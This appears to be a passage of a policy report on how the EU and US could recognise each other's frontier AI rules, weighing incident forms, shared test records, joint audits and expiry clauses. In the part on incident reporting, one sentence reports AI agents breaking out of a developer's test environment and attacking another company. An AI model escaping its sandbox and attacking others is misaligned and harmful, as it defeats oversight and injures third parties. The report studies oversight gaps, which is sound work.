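A common reply is that many of these duties produce more paperwork than safety. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* for choosing disclosure and incident reports over rigid technical requirements and approval before release. The field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so detailed rules might make developers spend money on the wrong precautions. On this view, Europe would lose little by accepting a simpler law.

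This is right about some duties. If a developer has already explained its biological tests in a framework for California, rewriting the explanation in the Code's format makes nobody safer. Neither, probably, does sending an update every four weeks on an incident that has not changed, or writing a second report on an experiment that both regulators accept. An agreement that removed this work would free safety staff to run more tests.

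A March report of the stolen weights would let the AI Office warn hospitals and ask cloud companies to look for the copied model. The same report after an attack in June would mostly help investigators. A reporting duty is better judged by whether officials could have acted on the information than by how many pages the report takes.

Reason Foundation's argument also depends on incident reports, because the foundation expects them to supply the evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that supports SB 53's approach, describes producing that evidence as the law's purpose. It concludes that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In July, AI agents broke out of a leading developer's test environment and attacked another company, and the law did not require anyone to tell the state.

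## How could a recognition agreement keep more of the protection?

If Europe accepted American compliance in full, it would give up some duties and weaken others. Negotiators could keep more of the protection by accepting only part of the other side's compliance work, by setting conditions, or by making recognition easy to withdraw. Two cases help compare these options: a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone, and a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which European law covers and American law does not.

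### A shared minimum

For many goods, EU law sets essential safety requirements, and member states have to admit products that meet them. An AI agreement could likewise combine recognition with a minimum by obliging both sides to cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and to require reports of stolen weights within 72 hours. That would deal with both cases and, like the weaker control in the earlier numerical example, recover part of the protection lost under full recognition.

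But the importing side could no longer ask for more than the minimum. Congress is unlikely to write the EU's concern about manipulation into American law, so the minimum would probably omit it, and the EU would have to admit models whose developers had never tested for manipulation. A shared minimum therefore suits weapons, hacking and loss of control, where the two sides want much the same thing. The agreement could leave other risks under EU law.

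A minimum also goes out of date. If algorithms keep becoming about six times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 3 × 10²³ in two years. If lowering the threshold needs both governments' consent, the one that prefers the old number can block the change. The agreement could instead let a government whose proposal is refused go back to applying its own rule. The government that refused would then risk its developers' easier access to the other's market.

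### Evidence without the verdict

The AI Office could instead accept American test records and audit reports but make every decision itself. European law would stay as it is, so the developer would still have to report the theft, and European duties would still apply to the smaller model.

Sharing evidence can save most of what full recognition would. Suppose, as before, that an assessment costs *a* for the work every jurisdiction needs and *b* for checking the results against one jurisdiction's rules. Two separate assessments cost 2(*a* + *b*). Sharing evidence saves *a*, and full recognition saves *a* + *b*. If *a* is $4 million and *b* is $1 million, sharing evidence saves $4 million of the possible $5 million, and Europe keeps its own rules. If *a* is $1 million and *b* is $4 million, it saves only $1 million of the $5 million.

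The AI Office now gets much of its evidence by asking developers. Stan reports that on 1 September 2026 the Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright. An independent American assessor's records would often be better evidence than a provider's answers to a questionnaire.

However, American assessors would have no duty to examine the 4 × 10²⁵ model, so the AI Office would have to get evidence about it from the developer. The Office might also keep its right to decide but stop using it, because staff who receive a 400-page American audit a week before a release may simply agree with it. One remedy is for the Office to evaluate a few randomly chosen models from scratch each year, so that neither developers nor American assessors know in advance which ones it will check.

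### Recognition that widens with trust

Nicolaidis and Shaffer call recognition "managed" when it falls between accepting everything and accepting nothing. Governments can vary the conditions a partner must meet beforehand, how automatically its firms gain access, which activities the arrangement covers, and what safeguards the host keeps afterwards, including the right to withdraw. For AI, the two sides could first accept each other's test data, then each other's assessors, and later certificates for particular requirements.

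It is hard to tell when the partner has earned the next step. Suppose American assessors and the AI Office independently judge the same 20 models and never seriously disagree. Their true rate of serious disagreement could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate they would agree on all 20 models about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 agreements in a row. If developers release 20 frontier models a year, both sides would have to assess every model for about three years. Even then, they might agree because they both miss the same problems.

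Three years is a long time in this industry, so companies would press for the next step sooner. They would also resist any step back, because they would already have arranged their compliance around the agreement. Managed recognition therefore keeps its protection only if governments are willing to narrow the agreement again.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's rules and supervision met international standards, and the country's own regulators would supervise its companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

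Civil aviation is one model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee airlines but cannot close a country's airspace, so individual countries impose the penalties. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in September 2023.

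Another is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Teams from other countries examine a government's laws and whether they work in practice. Countries with serious gaps go on a public "grey list" while they fix them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Listing has this effect without a formal ban because banks become more cautious.

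Certification has two advantages over an EU–US agreement. It would discourage developers from moving to a country without rules. It could also cover models that a company uses only internally, because a certified country would have to supervise every frontier developer on its territory, including those that sell nothing abroad.

Both precedents depend heavily on American power, because airlines want to fly to the United States and banks need access to dollars. But in frontier AI, the United States is the country whose certification would matter most. If the new organisation refused to certify it, European governments would have to cut their hospitals and banks off from most of the leading models. They probably wouldn't do it, and the US government would know that. The threat would be far more credible against a small country with one large data centre.

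A single yes-or-no certificate for a whole country also hides differences between requirements. For example, American law is stricter than European law on publication and internal use but weaker on inspection and manipulation.

| Design | Who decides whether a model is acceptable in Europe | Stolen weights, nobody hurt yet | The 4 × 10²⁵ model | If American rules become weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
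| Shared minimum | American regulators, down to the minimum | Developer reports if the minimum requires it | Covered if the minimum uses the EU threshold | Protection can fall to the minimum |
| Evidence only | AI Office | Developer reports under EU law | Covered, with little American evidence | EU duties remain, but evidence gets thinner |
| Managed recognition | AI Office at first, American regulators later for some requirements | Depends on which duties Europe has recognised | Covered unless Europe accepts the American threshold | Europe can narrow its recognition |
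| Certified jurisdictions | American regulators, while certified | Depends on the international standard | Depends on the international standard | The organisation can withdraw the certificate |

### What happened to EU–US data transfers

The EU has twice lost an arrangement for relying on American data protection. EU law lets companies send personal data abroad without special safeguards only if the European Commission finds that the destination protects the data adequately. This finding of equivalence is one-way, and the Commission can suspend or repeal it.

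Safe Harbor, the first arrangement with the United States, began in 2000. American companies declared that they followed a set of privacy principles, and US authorities could act against those that broke that commitment. After Edward Snowden disclosed NSA surveillance in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data.

In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that "adequate" protection must be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. A foreign country may use different means, but they have to work in practice. The court struck the arrangement down because the Commission had not established that American law met this test. US national-security demands overrode the privacy principles whenever the two conflicted, and Europeans had no effective legal remedy against US surveillance.

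Its replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 to July 2020. The Commission had relied on a directive from President Obama that limited surveillance and on a new ombudsperson in the State Department. The court found that American law still allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary. Europeans could not enforce the directive in court, and nothing showed that the ombudsperson could bind the intelligence agencies. The arrangement ended on the day of the judgment, when more than 5,000 companies were using it. Many switched to standard contracts, but in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers it had made under such contracts.

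The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It relies on an executive order by President Biden that requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate. It also relies on a Data Protection Review Court, which the attorney general created by regulation and whose decisions bind the agencies. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice, which does not appear to have ruled yet, and the framework seems to remain in force.

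The General Court assessed the situation as it stood in 2023, when the Commission made its decision, so it could not take later changes into account. In January 2025, for example, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which was supposed to review how the new safeguards worked. That left the board without a quorum.

An agreement could apply the essential-equivalence test to AI, although the AI Act does not require it. Under that test, a 15-day reporting deadline might be acceptable in place of a five-day one because it serves nearly the same purpose. SB 53's injury condition would fail for stolen weights, because officials may never hear of the theft.

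### Promises that the next president can withdraw

Both the Obama directive and the Biden order were executive promises, which a later president can revoke without asking Congress. This has already happened in AI policy. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. If the AI Office had been relying on those reports, it would have lost its evidence immediately.

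Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord are an even weaker basis for recognition, because the order is voluntary and the Accord is only a pledge. A statute is safer because changing it takes a public vote in Congress, though the FRONTIER Act bill shows that a new statute can also remove rules a partner relies on. Europe's delays to the AI Act show that its rules can change too. Each side should therefore recognise a specific text and stop recognising it if the text changes.

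In both data cases, recognition ended because a private citizen, Max Schrems, sued. The European Parliament called for the suspension of Privacy Shield in 2018, but the Commission, which had negotiated the arrangement, kept it. A successful lawsuit is less likely with AI. Schrems could point to his own data and to leaked documents, but a European citizen has no obvious way to learn that an American company guards its model weights badly, and might have trouble persuading a court that this affected her directly. An AI agreement therefore needs a way to end recognition that does not depend on a lawsuit.

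### One possible agreement

If the next Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, the two sides could build an agreement from six parts. It would recognise evidence at first, and accepting certificates later would require a separate decision for each requirement.

The two sides could adopt **a common incident form**. If either side's law required a report, the developer would send the form to both authorities within 72 hours. The form would state which model was involved, when the incident was discovered, whether the weights left the company's control, and who else may be in danger. The AI Office would hear of the March theft in time to warn hospitals, and neither side would have to change its definition of an incident. The drawback is that more officials would hold a description of a company's weaknesses. Extending the form to other countries would be slow. *Frontier AI Safety and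 Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

An agreement could require each side to send the other full records of its tests for weapons, hacking and loss-of-control risks, including the model's exact version and settings. The World Internet Conference calls for "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", which only the full records would provide, not a score alone. The AI Office would keep the right to repeat a test, and both sides would pay for secure storage and for specialists to read the records.

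Officials from both sides could **jointly audit verifiers** by watching licensed assessors at work, as the drug agencies watched each other's inspectors. If five developers each had one audit a year, and each side sent four officials to every audit for three weeks, each side would need 60 person-weeks a year, slightly more than one full-time job. Finding the officials would be harder than funding them. The United States would also have to grant export licences in advance, or European observers might be barred from the most important rooms.

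**Emergency powers.** Either side can restrict a model in its own market without waiting for the other, as EASA did when it grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. The side that imposes the restriction must notify its partner within 24 hours, and the restriction lapses after 90 days unless that side sends supporting evidence. A government could still misuse this power to protect a domestic company, but the evidence deadline makes that harder to sustain.

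**Automatic review.** Each side would have to announce any change to a recognised rule, and recognition of that rule would end 60 days later unless the partner confirmed it. For example, if the American under secretary raised the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ in June 2028 and Europe did not confirm the change, then by August Europe would stop relying on American supervision of models between the two thresholds. Under California's revocation clause, by contrast, someone has to notice the change first. The partner could also demand a review after a serious incident or a cancelled audit. Companies would have less certainty as a result.

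**An expiry date** would end the agreement after three years unless both sides renewed it, so each side's own rules would return if the governments did nothing. The EU's data-transfer decisions for the United Kingdom had a four-year limit. The Commission extended them by six months in 2025 while Britain was changing its data law, and renewed them that December. An expiry date would also let either government demand unrelated concessions, such as lower steel tariffs, in exchange for renewal every three years.

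| Part | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Common incident form | Early warning in both places | More places from which secrets can leak |
| Shared test data | Each regulator's own judgement | Specialists to read the records |
| Joint audits of verifiers | Knowledge of how assessors really work | Scarce staff, export licences |
| Emergency powers | Fast action in the home market | Risk of protectionism |
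| Automatic review | Protection when the other side's rules change | Less certainty for companies |
| Expiry date | Withdrawal without a lawsuit | Renewal becomes a bargaining chip |

The agreement would leave fundamental rights, manipulation and the acceptable level of risk to each side's own law. It would do the same for the duties on models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, until both sides used the same threshold.

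Some of this can start before Congress acts. A developer can already voluntarily send the same incident report to both governments, and the federal AI standards center could share test records with the AI Office if the developer agreed and no secret federal condition forbade it. The joint audits need assessors both sides trust, and the automatic review needs an American rule to monitor.

### Do the diplomatic proposals of late 2026 include recognition?

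Governments have made at least five international proposals since September. None contains a mechanism for recognising another country's rules, but some could supply parts of one.

British prime minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when the UK chairs it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If those standards specify how to run a test and record its results, they could help regulators accept each other's evidence.

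But the UK has little of its own to offer for recognition, because it plans to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK needs the support of both the United States and China. Recognition would not need both, since an agreement between the EU and the United States alone would cover most of the leading developers.

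A smaller British project may be a more useful precedent. On 12 November the UK and Norway signed a statement of intent under which a Norwegian agency will seek to work more closely with the British institute on testing models. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the statement is nonbinding and that the two governments aim to follow it with a memorandum. The memorandum could specify when Norway will rely on a British test instead of running its own.

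*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies promised in the Paris Call of 9 November to look for dangerous abilities in leading models and to warn each other of serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). Without a deadline or a set form, the promised warnings fall short of the incident report in the agreement above, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Call, could adopt such a form themselves.

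The Finnish–Norwegian initiative, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is more specific. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission supported it when it appeared on 21 September. It calls for mandatory testing before release, common standards, "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" and "trusted evaluation" in every region. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. This is close to what Trager and colleagues proposed, but without certificates or trade penalties. The United States, the UK and China were not among the first signatories. That week the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

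Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board comes closest to recognition. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, through which financial regulators coordinate their work and review one another, but which cannot bind governments. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before their release. If its members agreed to accept its test records, one evaluation could serve many countries. But Canada has not publicly promised that members would accept the records, and a board that only advised would add another test to those developers already face.

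When a reporter asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). The board still did not exist on 3 December, when he told reporters that it was urgently needed (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The board has some European support, since the open letter that Uuk describes asks EU leaders to back it.

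On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A framework that nearly 200 countries could agree on in twelve months would probably consist of principles. It might help by establishing common definitions, but it is unlikely to settle which American audits the AI Office should accept.

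The EU is renewing its push for a global pact, hoping that the midterm elections have weakened Trump's resistance, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress but expects it to take time. Congress is the right place to start on recognition because only it can give the United States a lasting federal rule for Europe to assess.

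### Objections from Brussels and Washington

European critics would say that any agreement imports weak American rules. That is correct for full recognition, but less so for an agreement that accepts only evidence, because the European duties remain. The stronger concern is that the AI Office may let its own testing skills decline once it depends on American tests, and that a future Commission under threat of tariffs could start accepting certificates before the joint audits had justified it. Negotiators could partly address this by requiring the AI Office to keep running a fixed number of its own evaluations and to publish the audit results before each new step, though neither requirement would stop a Commission that was determined to accept certificates early.

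American critics would object that the agreement imports European regulation. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who launched the Carolina Principles for the Trump administration, said governments should not regard each new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". Someone who takes that view will not want European officials attending audits in San Francisco. However, most of the duties are not new, because a developer that sells in Europe already has to satisfy the AI Office. The agreement would not extend European law to a company that sells only in the United States.

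The objection is stronger on access. Most frontier developers are American, so American companies would give European officials much more access than European companies would give American officials. In return, the United States would get faster entry for its companies, a role in the assessments of Mistral, and early reports when an American model causes harm in Europe. Whether that is a fair trade depends mostly on how far American officials trust European officials to keep information secret. American officials could begin by sharing test records that contain nothing about a company's defences, and see whether any of them leaked.
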